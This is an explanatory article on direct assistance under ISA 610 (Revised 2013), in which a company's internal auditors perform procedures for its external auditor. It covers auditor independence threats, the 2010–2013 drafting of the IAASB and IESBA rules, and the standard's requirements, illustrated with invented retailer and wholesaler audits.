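# Direct assistance: using a client's internal auditors on the external audit

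## What direct assistance is and why auditor independence matters

In direct assistance, a company's internal auditors carry out procedures for the external audit of its financial statements under the external auditor's direction, supervision and review. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), defines the term this way in *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013) and permits the practice within limits. The United Kingdom and Australia ban it. The dispute is about whether people on a company's payroll should be allowed to do part of its independent audit.

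### External and internal auditors

An external auditor is an outside accounting firm that examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they follow, in all material respects, the applicable accounting rules. An error is material if it could change the decisions of someone who relies on the statements, such as a shareholder or a bank. Most of these readers cannot inspect the company's books, so they depend on the opinion of an auditor who has. The auditor may use other people's help in reaching its opinion, but under ISA 610 it remains solely responsible for that opinion.

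An internal audit function is a company department, or sometimes a contractor, that gives the board and management assurance about how well the company governs itself, manages risks and runs its internal controls. Controls are routines, such as approvals and reconciliations, that prevent or catch errors and fraud. *Improving cooperation between internal and external audit*, by the European Confederation of Institutes of Internal Auditing (ECIIA), compares the two kinds of auditor. Internal auditors work for the organisation and report to its board or to the audit committee, a group of directors who oversee financial reporting and the auditors. They look at operational, compliance and governance risks as well as financial ones. External auditors are contractors who report to the shareholders, and they study controls only as far as they need to for their opinion on the accounts.

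The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, holds that internal audit must report directly to the governing body to stay objective and credible. The IAASB, which sets standards for external auditors, similarly considers reporting to management a significant threat to internal audit's objectivity unless other arrangements make up for it, such as giving internal auditors direct access to the board or having directors oversee their pay.

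Objectivity here means the ability to do a task without letting bias, a conflict of interest or other people's influence override one's professional judgement. An employee can be objective. For example, a head of internal audit who reports to the audit committee and runs no part of the business may be able to tell the finance director that his controls do not work. Independence, as required of external auditors, also means having no ties to the company, and employment is such a tie, whoever the employee reports to. The IAASB therefore states that internal auditors are not independent of the company in the way an external auditor must be.

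The word "independent" causes some confusion because internal auditors also apply it to their own work. The IIA definition, which ECIIA reproduces, calls internal auditing "an independent, objective assurance and consulting activity". *Standards Update Mapping new to old*, which compares the profession's newer standards with the earlier ones, describes this independence as freedom from conditions that threaten internal audit's ability to work without bias. The head of internal audit secures it through unrestricted access to senior management and the board. This means independence from the departments that internal auditors inspect, while the argument over direct assistance is about independence from the company itself.

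### Independence and the threats to it

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) sets out the rules on independence in its *Handbook of the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025). The Code divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind lets an auditor reach a conclusion without influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding facts and circumstances so significant that a "reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that somebody on the audit had lost their integrity, objectivity or scepticism. This imagined observer need not be an accountant, but knows the relevant facts and weighs them impartially.

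Auditors must appear independent even when their judgement really is free. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), the global organisation of accountancy bodies, gives the usual reason in *Exploring the IESBA Code*. Auditors have to follow up discrepancies, challenge the client's leadership, including the chief executive, and act if they suspect fraud. People who rely on the audit report cannot watch them do this, so they can only judge whether someone in the auditor's position would do it. If that position makes the auditor's honesty hard to believe, the report is of little use to readers, even if the auditor is honest.

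The external auditor's fee also comes from the client, so independence in this sense has never meant the absence of payment. The Code treats the fee as one source of pressure among several and tries to keep each at an acceptable level. It sorts the pressures into five categories of threat, and four of these bear on direct assistance. (The other, advocacy, is the danger that an accountant promotes a client's or employer's position too far to stay objective.) Consider an internal auditor at a chain of shops whom the external auditor asks to check the chain's stock:

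- **Self-interest** is the threat that a financial or other interest will sway her judgement. IESBA gives incentive pay from an employer as an example. If the chain pays her a bonus on profit, every missing crate she reports lowers the profit and perhaps the bonus.
- **Self-review** is the threat that people fail to judge properly work that they, or others in their organisation, did earlier. If her department told the board in spring that the stock records were reliable, a bad result in December embarrasses the department.
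- **Familiarity** arises from long or close relationships. She may have dealt with the same shop managers for ten years and accept their explanations too readily.
- **Intimidation** covers actual or perceived pressure that deters someone from acting objectively, and the Code's example for employees is a threat of dismissal over a disagreement about how to report something.

External auditors face these threats too. IFAC illustrates intimidation with a chief executive who threatens to fire the audit firm because it wants more time to examine overseas transactions. But an audit firm usually has other clients, so it depends less on any one of them than an internal auditor depends on her only employer, who also decides on her promotion. The difference is smaller when one client matters a great deal to the firm, as in IFAC's example, but it probably never disappears.

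Close supervision can catch careless or slanted work, so it deals fairly well with doubts about an internal auditor's independence of mind. It does less for the appearance of independence. The IAASB concedes that excessive direct assistance may affect how people perceive the independence of the audit, even when the external auditor directs, supervises and reviews all of it. The Code's independence rules apply to the engagement team, meaning the partners, staff and others who perform the audit. IESBA defines that team to exclude internal auditors who give direct assistance. They therefore don't have to meet the independence rules, which they would fail as employees of the client, even though they do the same kind of work as the team's junior members.

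### Three ways internal audit enters an external audit

Direct assistance is easier to judge when compared with the two other ways an external auditor can use internal audit. A stock count shows the differences. Suppose a retailer has 200 shops, and the staff of each shop count their stock at the year end. If the stock is material, the external auditor must attend the counting unless this is impracticable. According to Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, which reproduces an earlier British and Irish edition of the stock standard (ISA 501), attendance involves evaluating management's instructions for the count, watching whether staff follow them, inspecting the goods and performing test counts.

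The auditor does test counts in two directions. Picking items from the retailer's count records and looking for them on the shelf exposes recorded stock that isn't there. Picking items from the shelf and looking for them in the records exposes goods that the staff failed to write down.

No firm will send people to all 200 shops. What it does about this depends on how it uses internal audit.

| Use of internal audit | Who plans the shop visits | Who performs the tests | Who checks the work |
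|---|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge about risks | External auditor, after questioning internal audit | External auditor | External auditor's senior staff |
| Completed work | Internal audit, for its own purposes | Internal auditors | Internal audit, then the external auditor, who repeats some tests |
| Direct assistance | External auditor | Internal auditors, on the external auditor's instructions | External auditor |

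If a company has an internal audit function, the external auditor must question suitable people in it when assessing the risk of material misstatement. The internal auditors might mention, for example, that a dozen shops in one region keep losing stock, and the audit firm would then send its own staff there. This raises little difficulty about independence because the internal auditors have supplied information, as the company's accountants and warehouse managers do, and the external auditor still gathers the evidence.

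The external auditor can go further by using work that internal audit has already completed. For example, a client's internal auditors may have observed stock counts in 60 shops during an autumn programme against theft and reported to the audit committee. They would have visited those shops even without the external audit. The IAASB lists observing stock counts among the work that an external auditor can use. The audit firm first has to judge whether the internal audit function is objective, competent and systematic in its methods. It then reads the reports, tests whether the work is good enough for the audit, and reperforms part of it. If a count can't be repeated because some of the stock has been sold, the standard allows the auditor to examine similar items instead. If the work is good enough, the firm can visit fewer shops itself or visit them at another time.

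With direct assistance, the internal auditors carry out tests for the external auditor, so there is no earlier work to evaluate. The external auditor chooses the 60 shops and writes the instructions on what to test and how to record it. The retailer's internal auditors follow these instructions on the night of the count, and their working papers go into the external auditor's file. The firm reviews the results and checks some of them against the underlying evidence. Because the internal auditors are not independent, the IAASB expects the firm to supervise them more extensively than its own staff. The external auditor still makes the significant judgements, such as whether the firm has tested enough shops.

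An internal auditor's count of the tins on a shelf could thus be completed work or direct assistance, depending on whose audit she is working on. The bans single out direct assistance even though it gives more control to the external auditor, who designs the test and gives the orders. The Chartered IIA, the internal auditors' professional body in Britain, notes that the British standard still lets external auditors use internal audit's work but prohibits internal auditors from directly assisting them. One possible reason is that completed work remains the company's own, and the external auditor assesses it at arm's length like other evidence from the client, whereas under direct assistance a company employee produces part of the external audit itself. Direct assistance may seem better controlled to someone who cares mainly about the quality of the evidence, but worse to someone who cares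 about how the audit looks to outsiders.

### Why auditors and companies want it

The professional body ACCA (the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants) weighs the threat to independence, real or perceived, against several benefits. Internal auditors can share their knowledge of the company with the external auditor, and some have expertise in particular areas. Direct assistance also leads the two groups to talk more and gives the external team more time for significant issues. In the retailer's case, an internal auditor already knows how the stock system works and which back room holds the customer returns. In the draft that opened the revision of ISA 610, the IAASB (2010) reported a perception that its standards did not reflect how external auditors should use such knowledge to make their audits more effective. However, the acquaintance with the company that makes internal auditors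 useful also creates the familiarity threat.

Speed matters most when much of the work falls on one date. If the firm wants test counts in 60 shops on the same evening and has 20 people free, it can borrow staff or spread the counts over several days. But when a count is not held at the year end, the auditor must perform additional procedures to cover the period in between, as the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales explains in *Considerations for remote inventory audit testing*.

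The financial saving is harder to estimate. An hour of an internal auditor's work replaces an hour that the audit firm would otherwise bill, and the company already pays her salary. But she has less time for her own work, and the firm spends more time reviewing her work than it would its own trainee's. ECIIA argues that cooperation between internal and external auditors avoids duplication and saves resources, but it is referring to shared planning and the exchange of reports, where no employee carries out the external auditor's procedures. Direct assistance is probably cheaper in many audits, but the general argument for cooperation doesn't establish by how much.

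### Who writes the rules

Two international boards set the rules relevant to direct assistance. The IAASB's standards govern how auditors perform audits, including when they may use internal auditors. The IESBA's Code governs accountants' conduct, including who must be independent. The Public Interest Oversight Board oversees both boards. Neither board can compel auditors in any country to follow its texts. That requires national law and national standard setters, such as the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) in the United Kingdom and the Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) in Australia, which issue their own editions of the ISAs.

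A national edition may add requirements to the international text, and ISA 610 explicitly allows this. If a country's law or regulation prohibits direct assistance, the paragraphs about it do not apply there, and an auditor who obeys the prohibition still complies with the ISAs. The AUASB relied on this provision when it prohibited direct assistance to preserve auditor independence, and it maintained that its standard did not diverge from ISA 610.

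## How the international rule was drafted, 2010 to 2013

Before 2013 the ISAs had no rule on direct assistance. The old ISA 610 covered internal audit's completed work and stated that it did not deal with internal auditors who carry out procedures for the external auditor. Auditors could take this to mean that the IAASB disapproved of the practice, or only that the standard did not cover it. According to the IAASB's *Proposed International Standards on Auditing* (2010), some countries' standards allowed direct assistance and others did not, and the practice was common in many countries. APESB's *Update on IESBA's proposed amendments to the definition of Engagement Team* (2013), a staff paper for the board that writes Australia's ethics code for accountants, calls it a US practice that had drawn criticism elsewhere.

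The IAASB had last revised the substance of ISA 610 in March 1994. When it reissued the standard in a clearer format in 2008, several commenters pointed out that internal audit had changed since 1994. The board approved a project to revise the standard in March 2009. The IAASB's *Using the Work of Internal Auditors*, its public record of the project, lists direct assistance among the likely key issues from the start.

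The IAASB had heard complaints that external auditors made too little use of what internal auditors know, and also that they relied on internal auditors too much. It therefore wanted the same standard to both encourage and limit the use of internal audit.

### The July 2010 draft

The IAASB published its draft in July 2010 and took comments until 15 November. Representatives of the internal audit profession, the ethics board (IESBA) and the International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions, which brings together state audit offices, had helped develop it. The draft soon appeared to contradict the IESBA's own Code.

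The board thought the old standard's ambiguity about direct assistance was not in the public interest. It decided to remove the ambiguity by permitting the practice under conditions, wherever national law allows it. An external auditor who wanted to use internal auditors would first assess each one's objectivity and competence. Anyone rated low on either would be ruled out, even if rated high on the other. The external auditor would then decide what work to assign, based mainly on how much judgement it needed.

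The IAASB barred internal auditors from making significant judgements in the audit. In the retailer's case, they could count the winter coats in a stockroom, but the external auditor would have to evaluate management's estimate of how much value the unsold coats had lost. The IAASB also barred internal auditors from helping to test whether internal audit's own completed work was good enough for the external audit, because they would be assessing their own department.

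The board let the external auditor alone decide whether to use direct assistance, because it feared that companies would push for direct assistance to save money, at the expense of audit quality. The auditor would not have to defend the decision to the client's directors or get their approval beforehand, but would still tell them about any plan to use it when outlining the audit.

An analysis of likely effects accompanied the draft. The IAASB expected external auditors to do less work and internal auditors to do more. It acknowledged that direct assistance might threaten the external auditor's independence in fact and in perception. It predicted that the safeguards would "reduce actual threats to an acceptable level" but made no such prediction about perceived threats, although the Code requires independence in appearance as well as independence of mind.

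The IAASB asked respondents whether ISA 610 should cover direct assistance. It also asked whether, if so, external auditors should have to weigh the proposed factors when assigning work to internal auditors, and whether their supervision should reflect that internal auditors are not independent. The board did not ask whether it should prohibit the practice, though respondents could argue for that under a general question about public interest concerns.

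### Responses and the clash with the ethics code

Many respondents agreed that the standard should deal with direct assistance, according to IESBA's *Change to the Definition of “Engagement Team” in the Code of Ethics* (2013), a staff account of how the ethics board reached its decisions. They agreed because auditors in some countries already used internal auditors in this way, and a standard could at least set limits. Those who accepted the practice generally wanted it allowed in narrower circumstances than the use of internal auditors' completed work. The IAASB's draft did little to separate the two, proposing nearly the same tests of objectivity, competence and judgement for both. According to APESB, the Australian AUASB submitted that direct assistance was not best practice in Australia and asked for more guidance on safeguards.

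A comment about the ethics code held up the standard for more than a year. The Code required every member of the engagement team to be independent of the client. It defined the team as the partners and staff performing the engagement, plus any individuals "engaged by the firm or a network firm" who perform assurance procedures on it. (A network firm is another firm in the same group, such as the Spanish member of a global accounting network.) An internal auditor who tests stock records on the external auditor's instructions performs the same procedures as the firm's junior staff, so she seems to belong to the team. But she can't be independent of the client, because the client employs her. An audit firm that did what the new ISA 610 permitted would therefore apparently break the Code.

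The IESBA set up a task force and concluded that there was no real conflict. It explained in *Proposed Change to the Definition of “Engagement Team”* (2012) that an internal auditor who gives direct assistance is not one of the firm's partners or staff, and the firm has not engaged her, so she had never been on the engagement team. But several respondents had read the definition differently, so the board decided to write the exclusion into it.

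The IESBA also asked the IAASB to change ISA 610. One of its suggestions, meant to protect the perceived independence of the audit, was that the external auditor should tell the client's directors how much direct assistance it planned to use and reach a shared understanding with them that the amount was not excessive. The 2010 draft had limited the directors' involvement in case the company pressed for more direct assistance, but the new text gave them a role in preventing excessive use.

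The IAASB settled its wording in December 2011, with tighter limits on the work that internal auditors could do. The board's meeting highlights, IAASB (2011), record that it would hold back the part on direct assistance until the IESBA had resolved the ethical question. In March 2012 it released only the requirements on completed work, which it did not want to delay any longer. It had originally planned to publish the whole standard in September 2011.

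### The consultation on the engagement team

The IESBA put its new definition out for comment in February 2012 and received 46 responses by the end of May. Jackson (2012) sorted the responses by type of respondent in *Definition of Engagement Team*, a staff summary for the board.

| Respondents | Supported the change | Had some concerns | Opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountancy bodies | 24 | 2 | 2 |
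| Audit firms | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulators and public authorities | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Other professional organisations | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Individuals and others | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 37 | 4 | 5 |

The supporters were an overwhelming majority by number of letters, as Jackson says, but 30 of the 37 letters came from accountancy bodies and audit firms, whose members would be the ones using direct assistance. The six firms were BDO, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, Grant Thornton, KPMG and PwC. Some supporters had less of a commercial interest, including the state audit offices of the United States and the United Kingdom.

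The table's row for regulators includes two letters opposing the change. One came from audit regulators in eleven European countries, which the table counts as one respondent: the Czech Republic, France, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia, Spain and Switzerland. Spain's accounting and auditing institute, ICAC, sent the other. In France, the Netherlands and Spain, the national accountancy body supported the change while the audit regulator opposed it. The remaining opponents were two German bodies, the Institut der Wirtschaftsprüfer (IDW) and the Wirtschaftsprüferkammer, and one anonymous writer.

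The eleven regulators gave reasons that went well beyond the definition. They argued that internal auditors who help with an external audit are still employees of the client, so the auditor's independence is no longer assured. Regulators also don't oversee internal auditors' competence and objectivity as they do for external auditors. And a client could press the audit firm to use its internal auditors to lower the fee. The IAASB had tried to address that danger in 2010 by leaving the decision to the auditor, but this probably doesn't do much for a firm that is afraid of losing the client. ICAC added that direct assistance creates a conflict of interest with the external auditor's objectives that is difficult or impossible to remove.

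The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which represents financial market regulators, had concerns but did not oppose the change outright. It asked whether the IESBA had considered that these internal auditors perform procedures under the external auditor's direction, supervision and review. It also asked the board to make clear that the Code was meant to help where direct assistance was allowed, not to establish whether the practice was appropriate. The IESBA accepted this second request.

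Other respondents looked for loopholes in the wording. The IDW worried about the argument that internal auditors are not "engaged" by the audit firm. If that word covered only people the firm hires directly, a firm could keep anybody off the engagement team, and so outside the independence rules, by hiring them through another organisation. The IESBA replied that this reading was too literal. Team members work under an employment contract or another contractual arrangement with the firm, and the board saw no need to be more specific.

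The IDW also worried that, where an audit firm provides internal audit services to a client, the exclusion might take the firm's own staff off the engagement team just because they did internal audit work. The IESBA answered that the Code treats staff who provide only internal audit services as providing a non-audit service. It thought the same people were unlikely to work on the external audit as well, because of the self-review threat.

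ACCA asked about employees who do similar checks outside the internal audit function, and suggested that the definition exclude them as well. The board refused. The deciding factor, in its view, was that people in an internal audit function follow a systematic and disciplined approach, including quality control. A finance manager who checks a colleague's reconciliations every month is part of the company's controls, so the external auditor has to test her work and can't use her for direct assistance.

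### Whether the boards only redefined the problem

The eleven regulators' sharpest objection was that the IESBA had dealt with internal auditors' lack of independence by changing a definition. In the part of their letter that APESB quotes, they argued that the external auditor would direct, supervise and review internal auditors in the same way as ordinary team members, so excluding the internal auditors from the team was "a contradiction in terms". They added that the exclusion "doesn't resolve the lack of independence of these individuals".

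The charge of contradiction is the weaker part of this criticism. The December 2011 text required external auditors, when supervising internal auditors, to take account of their lack of independence, so the IAASB was not asking for identical treatment. The definition of the engagement team also already excluded external experts, so working on an audit had never been enough to make someone a member. For example, a property valuer hired by the audit firm to check the value of a client's warehouses contributes to the audit without joining the team. The comparison is limited, though, because the audit firm chooses and pays the valuer, whereas the client employs the internal auditor.

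The regulators' other point is harder to answer. An internal auditor keeps the same employer, colleagues and bonus when the IESBA excludes her from the definition of the engagement team. The IESBA's argument that the audit firm never engaged her fits the wording of the old definition, but it relies on her contract being with the client. The independence rules exist to guard against bias, and that contract is a reason to suspect it.

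The IESBA replied that the protection lay in ISA 610, and did not claim that the new definition made anyone independent. It agreed with the IAASB that adequate direction, supervision and review could keep direct assistance to suitable areas and let the external auditor deal with the risks to audit quality. On this view, the new definition only removed a conflict between two texts, and the safeguards in the auditing standard dealt with the threat.

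This reply is better than it may look, because the exclusion applies only when the external auditor complies with ISA 610. In 2012 IESBA said that a firm impairs its independence if it uses direct assistance in a way that ISA 610 does not allow. If a firm lets the retailer's internal auditor decide how much value the unsold coats have lost, the exclusion no longer covers her, and the firm has an ethics problem as well as a badly run audit.

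Three accountancy bodies, the European federation FEE and its Danish and Spanish counterparts, wanted to delete the reference to ISA 610 so that the definition of the engagement team would always exclude internal auditors. The IESBA consulted the IAASB and rejected the proposal because it would have redefined the team without directing readers to the conditions and safeguards.

Respondents also proposed stronger limits:

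- One wanted the external auditor to repeat procedures independently in each area where internal auditors had worked, and to find minimal variation in the results. The same respondent thought that internal auditors' contributions of both kinds, completed work and direct assistance, should not together form a significant portion of the audit.
- Another asked the board to consider whether direct assistance should be allowed at all in audits of public interest entities, a category that includes listed companies and has stricter independence rules under the Code.
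- A third argued that completed work has much the same effect on an external audit as direct assistance, so the safeguards for the two should match.

The IESBA preferred to keep all the safeguards in ISA 610 because the Code does not apply to internal auditors and external auditors need the safeguards at hand during an audit. The board also didn't want two sets of safeguards, and it feared that detailed guidance in the Code would suggest that direct assistance was a core part of an external audit. These are sensible reasons for choosing ISA 610 over the Code, but they don't address the question about public interest entities, and the staff account in IESBA records no specific reply to it.

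Some respondents saw no public interest justification for explicitly permitting direct assistance. The boards again answered that ambiguity was against the public interest, but a ban would have been just as clear. A better argument for permission is that direct assistance was already common in many countries. An international ban would have conflicted with the national standards that allowed it, while a conditional permission left every country free to be stricter. In effect, the IAASB set the conditions for direct assistance and let each country decide whether to allow it.

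The boards did less to address how an audit looks to others. The IESBA justified only one safeguard on that ground, the conversation with the client's directors, and shareholders and banks take no part in it. A reader of the accounts who distrusts an audit partly performed by the client's employees would hardly be reassured to learn that the client's directors found the amount of direct assistance acceptable.

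### Final approval and the two effective dates

Both boards met in New York in the second week of December 2012. The leaders of their task forces had already talked to one of the regulators that had commented, to understand its objections. The IAASB made limited changes to its text on direct assistance, and the IESBA agreed changes to the definition, but neither took a final vote. The IESBA wanted to consult its advisory group about the more significant comments first, and the IAASB waited for the IESBA. According to *Using the Work of Internal Auditors (Including Direct Assistance)* (2013), the paper for the IAASB's next meeting, the IAASB's task force regarded the changes to ISA 610 as fine-tuning and saw no need for another public consultation.

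On 31 January 2013 the IESBA approved the definition by teleconference. Sixteen of its eighteen members were present, and all voted in favour. A new sentence in the definition excludes from the team "individuals within the client's internal audit function who provide direct assistance", provided the external auditor complies with ISA 610 (Revised 2013).

A footnote to the definition explains that ISA 610 limits direct assistance and that law or regulation may prohibit it, and concludes that "the use of direct assistance is restricted to situations where it is permitted". This conclusion is close to a tautology, but it mattered because the IESBA did not want the Code to appear to endorse direct assistance, which had been IOSCO's concern. The IAASB paper describes the footnote as "critical to the definition being acceptable to the IESBA".

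The IAASB approved the completed standard at its meeting in Brussels on 12–14 February. It made matching changes to the definition of the engagement team in its two quality control standards, ISA 220 for individual audits and ISQC 1 for firms. The staff proposed copying the footnote into both standards for consistency with the Code, although the introduction to ISA 610 already made the same points.

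There was less agreement than the votes suggest. The AUASB's *ASA 610 (Revised 2013), ASA 315 (Revised) and Conforming Amendments* (2013), written on the first day of the Brussels meeting, attributed the apparent acceptance of the rules to the IAASB's "limitations and safeguards" approach. The paper also reports that the British FRC had announced that day that it could not justify direct assistance.

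Both boards published their texts on 19 March 2013. The IAASB's technical director, James Gunn, stressed in the announcement (IAASB, 2013) that the standard did not require or encourage auditors to use internal auditors in this way, or even to consider it. The IAASB added "2013" to the title to distinguish the standard from the incomplete version of March 2012.

The two parts of ISA 610 took effect a year apart because they had separate histories. The requirements on completed work applied to audits of financial statements for periods ending on or after 15 December 2013, and those on direct assistance to periods ending on or after 15 December 2014. The IAASB shaded the direct assistance requirements grey in the published standard so that readers could distinguish them from the rest. For a company whose financial year ends on 31 December, the rules on completed work first applied to the audit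 of the 2013 accounts, and those on direct assistance to the audit of the 2014 accounts. For a 30 June year end, they first applied to the audits of the June 2014 and June 2015 accounts respectively.

The IESBA gave its new definition the later date too, so that the permission and the exclusion would start together. It had first planned to bring the definition into force three months after approval. Firms could adopt the definition early. (The IAASB's project record gives the later date for periods "beginning" on or after 15 December 2014, which would postpone the start by about a year. The standard and the announcement both have "ending".)

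### The definition since 2022

Both boards have since rewritten the definition. The IAASB changed it when it revised its quality management standards, including ISA 220 (Revised). The IESBA unanimously approved changes to the Code at its November–December 2022 meeting (IESBA, *Basis for Conclusions*). The Institute of Singapore Chartered Accountants explains in its consultation on adopting the new text that the purpose was to align the Code with the IAASB's standards (ISCA, 2023).

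ISA 220 (Revised) and the Code now define the engagement team as the partners and staff who perform the engagement and any other individuals who perform procedures on it. ISA 220 (Revised) refers to audit procedures because it covers only audits, while the Code's definition also covers other engagements. Both definitions exclude external experts, as well as internal auditors who provide direct assistance.

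Under the new wording, membership of the team no longer depends on whether the audit firm engaged the person. In 2012 the IESBA could argue that internal auditors had never met the definition and that it was only clarifying this. Under the present definition, an internal auditor who tests stock for the external auditor would be a member of the team without the express exclusion, because she performs procedures on the audit. The boards have therefore adopted the functional view of the team that IOSCO raised in 2012, while keeping the exception for direct assistance.

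## What the 2013 standard requires

An external auditor who wants to use direct assistance must follow paragraphs 26 to 35 and 37 of ISA 610 (Revised 2013). Paragraphs A31 to A41 explain how to apply them, and A35 brings in some of the guidance on using work that internal audit has already completed. These rules are still current. The 2025 handbook lists three standards that have not yet taken effect, and none of them is a new ISA 610 (IAASB, 2025).

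An invented example illustrates each rule. A wholesaler sells kitchen equipment to restaurants on credit, and on 31 December about 2,000 restaurants owe it money. The audit firm picks 100 of these balances to test whether the debts exist, the amounts are right and the customers are likely to pay. The wholesaler has four internal auditors, Ruth, Owen, Helen and Farid, whose department reports to the audit committee. The firm considers giving them 60 of the 100 balances to test.

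### The legal check

The firm first has to find out whether law or regulation prohibits direct assistance. If it does, the other requirements on direct assistance do not apply (paragraph 26), and the wholesaler's internal auditors can't test any of the 100 balances for the firm.

This check takes more work in a group of companies, where one firm audits the group's combined accounts and other firms may audit the subsidiaries. A group auditor who is subject to a ban should consider whether it also covers the subsidiaries' auditors and, if so, tell them (paragraph A31). The Australian ban covers the audit of an overseas part of a group if auditors conduct that audit under Australian standards (AUASB, 2013). If the wholesaler were such a subsidiary, the plan for the 60 balances could not go ahead, even if the wholesaler's own country allowed direct assistance.

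Of these measures, only a ban eliminates the problem that the internal auditor works for the client. Under the other requirements, the firm can only try to limit the consequences.

### Which internal auditors may help

Where direct assistance is legal, the firm must assess the competence of the internal auditors who would provide it, whether anything threatens their objectivity, and how serious any threat is (paragraph 27). As part of this, it must ask them about their interests and relationships.

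Paragraph A32 lists factors that may matter, including how well the internal audit department's position in the company and its policies support objectivity. The other factors concern the individual internal auditor: family or personal ties to someone who works in or runs the area being audited, an association with the department being audited, and significant financial interests in the company.

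Suppose the firm learns the following about the four internal auditors:

- Ruth is married to the manager of credit control, the department that chases unpaid invoices.
- Owen worked in credit control until August.
- Helen has spent most of her career inspecting warehouses and has little experience of customer accounts.
- Farid has several years' experience of testing customer accounts and no connection with credit control.

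The firm may not use anyone whose objectivity is under significant threat or who lacks the competence for the proposed work (paragraph 28). It can't use Ruth because she would be checking her husband's department. It shouldn't use Owen either, since some of the balances date from his time in credit control. He probably knows the customer accounts better than Farid does, but competence can't make up for a lack of objectivity.

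Helen's case is different because the competence test depends on the task. She has seen thousands of signed delivery notes in warehouses, so she can compare a balance with one. She shouldn't check the report that sorts unpaid invoices by age unless she first learns how the system produces it. The firm can therefore give Farid any of the work it is allowed to hand over, but Helen only some of it.

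The standard does not define a "significant" threat. Under paragraph A33, some threats are too serious for any safeguard, but its examples are of tasks, such as making important judgements, not of people. According to IESBA, a respondent to its consultation complained that ISA 610 gave too little guidance on which threats are unacceptable and which ones safeguards can overcome. Ruth is an easy case, but two audit firms could reasonably disagree about an internal auditor who left credit control three years ago.

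In these checks, questions about relatives and former colleagues address the familiarity threat, and questions about shares and other financial interests address part of the self-interest threat. The checks depend heavily on honest answers. If Ruth and her husband use different surnames and she doesn't mention the marriage, the firm may never find out.

The checks also leave out the most obvious financial interest, because paragraph A32 makes an exception for pay on the same terms as that of colleagues of similar rank. Farid's salary therefore doesn't count as a significant financial interest. On this wording, a bonus linked to the wholesaler's profit doesn't count either if colleagues at his level get the same one. The firm could still consider the bonus, because the list of factors isn't exhaustive and includes whether the directors oversee internal auditors' pay. But the firm doesn't have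 to treat an ordinary bonus as a reason to exclude him.

If a normal salary counted as a significant threat to objectivity, paragraph 28 would exclude every internal auditor on the company's payroll. The IAASB could hardly have drafted the standard that way while still permitting direct assistance. IESBA records that one respondent wanted external auditors to stop using even internal audit's completed work when its objectivity was under significant threat, but made an exception for the threat that comes from being an employee.

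### Which tasks they may do

The firm next decides what Farid and Helen can work on. It has to consider how much judgement a task takes, how high the risk of material misstatement is, and what it has learned about the two of them (paragraph 29). Within those considerations it has some discretion, but paragraph 30 rules out four kinds of work entirely:

- **Significant judgements in the audit (30(a)).** Paragraph A19 gives examples, including assessing the risks of material misstatement, deciding whether the auditor has tested enough, and evaluating significant accounting estimates. Another is whether management was right to prepare the accounts on the assumption that the company will stay in business.
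- **Higher-risk areas where the work needs more than limited judgement (30(b)).**
- **Work in which the internal auditors were themselves involved (30(c)),** if internal audit has reported on it to management or the directors, or is going to.
- **The external auditor's decisions about internal audit (30(d)),** such as whether the department's work is good enough to use.

The second prohibition applies only when high risk and more than limited judgement occur together. Internal auditors may work in a higher-risk area if the task requires only limited judgement. In a lower-risk area, they may also do a task that requires more than limited judgement, as long as the judgement isn't significant. The firm then has to consider whether to give them less of the work or supervise it more closely.

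The IAASB illustrates this with customer debts. Companies sort their unpaid invoices by age in an ageing report and use it to estimate how much they will never collect. They deduct this estimate, called the provision, from the debts in the accounts. If the value of the debts is a higher-risk area, an internal auditor may still check that the ageing is accurate, because an invoice's age is a matter of fact. But only the external auditor may evaluate whether the provision is large enough (paragraph A38).

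The standard's example about customer confirmations affects the 60 balances more. Auditors often write directly to customers, asking them to confirm what they owe. The external auditor must keep control of these requests and evaluate the results, so internal auditors can do neither. They may help collect the information the external auditor needs to explain a difference between a customer's reply and the company's records (paragraph A37).

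In the wholesaler's audit, several restaurant chains are in financial difficulty, so the firm treats the value of the debts as higher risk. It considers the risk that the debts don't exist to be fairly low. The work then divides as follows:

| Task | May Farid or Helen do it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether testing 100 balances is enough | No | Significant judgement (30(a), A19) |
| Send the confirmation requests and evaluate the replies | No | The external auditor must control them (A37) |
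| Collect documents that may explain a difference in a customer's reply | Yes | Gathering information only (A37) |
| Match balances to invoices, signed delivery notes and later payments | Yes | Limited judgement and lower risk (29) |
| Check the age of each invoice in the ageing report | Yes, Farid only | Limited judgement, despite the higher risk (A38); Helen lacks the competence (28(b)) |
| Decide whether the provision is large enough | No | Higher risk and more than limited judgement (30(b), A38) |
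| Decide whether Farid is objective enough to help | No | Decision about internal audit (30(d)) |

The firm therefore can't give the internal auditors all the work on 60 balances. Its own staff write to all 100 customers, evaluate the replies and judge whether the debts are worth what the accounts show. The internal auditors can only check documents for some of the balances.

They can't do it on all 60, either. Suppose Farid and Helen tested eight of these balances for internal audit in October, and the department reported the results to the audit committee. Paragraph 30(c) prevents them from testing the eight again for the external auditor, since finding an error would show that their own report was wrong. That leaves 52 for them to test. The firm can test the eight itself or consider using the October results as completed work, in which case it has to evaluate the department's work and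 repeat some of it.

The IAASB included 30(c) and 30(d) to deal with the self-review threat, but it is unclear how broadly 30(c) applies. Suppose internal audit also told the audit committee in spring that the wholesaler's invoicing controls were working well. If Farid now finds that a customer never received the ovens on its invoice, he casts doubt on that report. On a broad reading, he shouldn't test the invoice because the test relates to the earlier review. On a narrow reading, he may, because reviewing controls and testing one balance are separate work. A firm that took the broad reading would have little work to give internal auditors who had done their own jobs thoroughly. The narrow reading would let Farid do the test even though he has a reason to hope he finds no errors.

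Two further exclusions concern fraud. Internal auditors should not take part in the external auditor's discussion of fraud risks, although the external auditor may ask them about such risks. They also should not decide on unannounced audit procedures (paragraph A36). If the firm wants to inspect deliveries at a depot without warning, Farid may not choose the depot or the day. The guidance refers to ISA 240, the auditing standard on fraud. The IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025) replaces that standard for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

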